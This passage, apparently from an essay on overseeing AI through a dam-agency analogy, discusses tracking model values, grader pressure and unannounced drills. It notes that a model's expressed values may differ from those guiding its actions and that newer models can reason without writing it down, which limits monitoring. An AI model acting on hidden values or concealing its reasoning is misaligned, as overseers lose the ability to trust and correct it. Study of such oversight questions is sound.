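| Response to a new goal | The board orders more water for the farms | The water takes longer to arrive each time |
| Source of new goals | The agency records who asked for each change | Requests from farmers continue but changes stop |
| Pull of the grader | The developer repeats the test by Højmark and colleagues on every new model | The gap between the two copies grows |

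Developers could also track the values their models express. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 conversations to compare Claude models on a few scales, such as one from emotional warmth to rigor. But the values a model expresses in conversation may differ from those that guide its actions. Reading its written reasoning may not show whether they do, because Lindsey reports that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

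Takeover drills give the most direct evidence, but staff can prepare if they know the date, and a drill on a calm day tests very little. The agency should hold some drills without notice, and use a simulator for storms that would be too dangerous to practise on the real dam.
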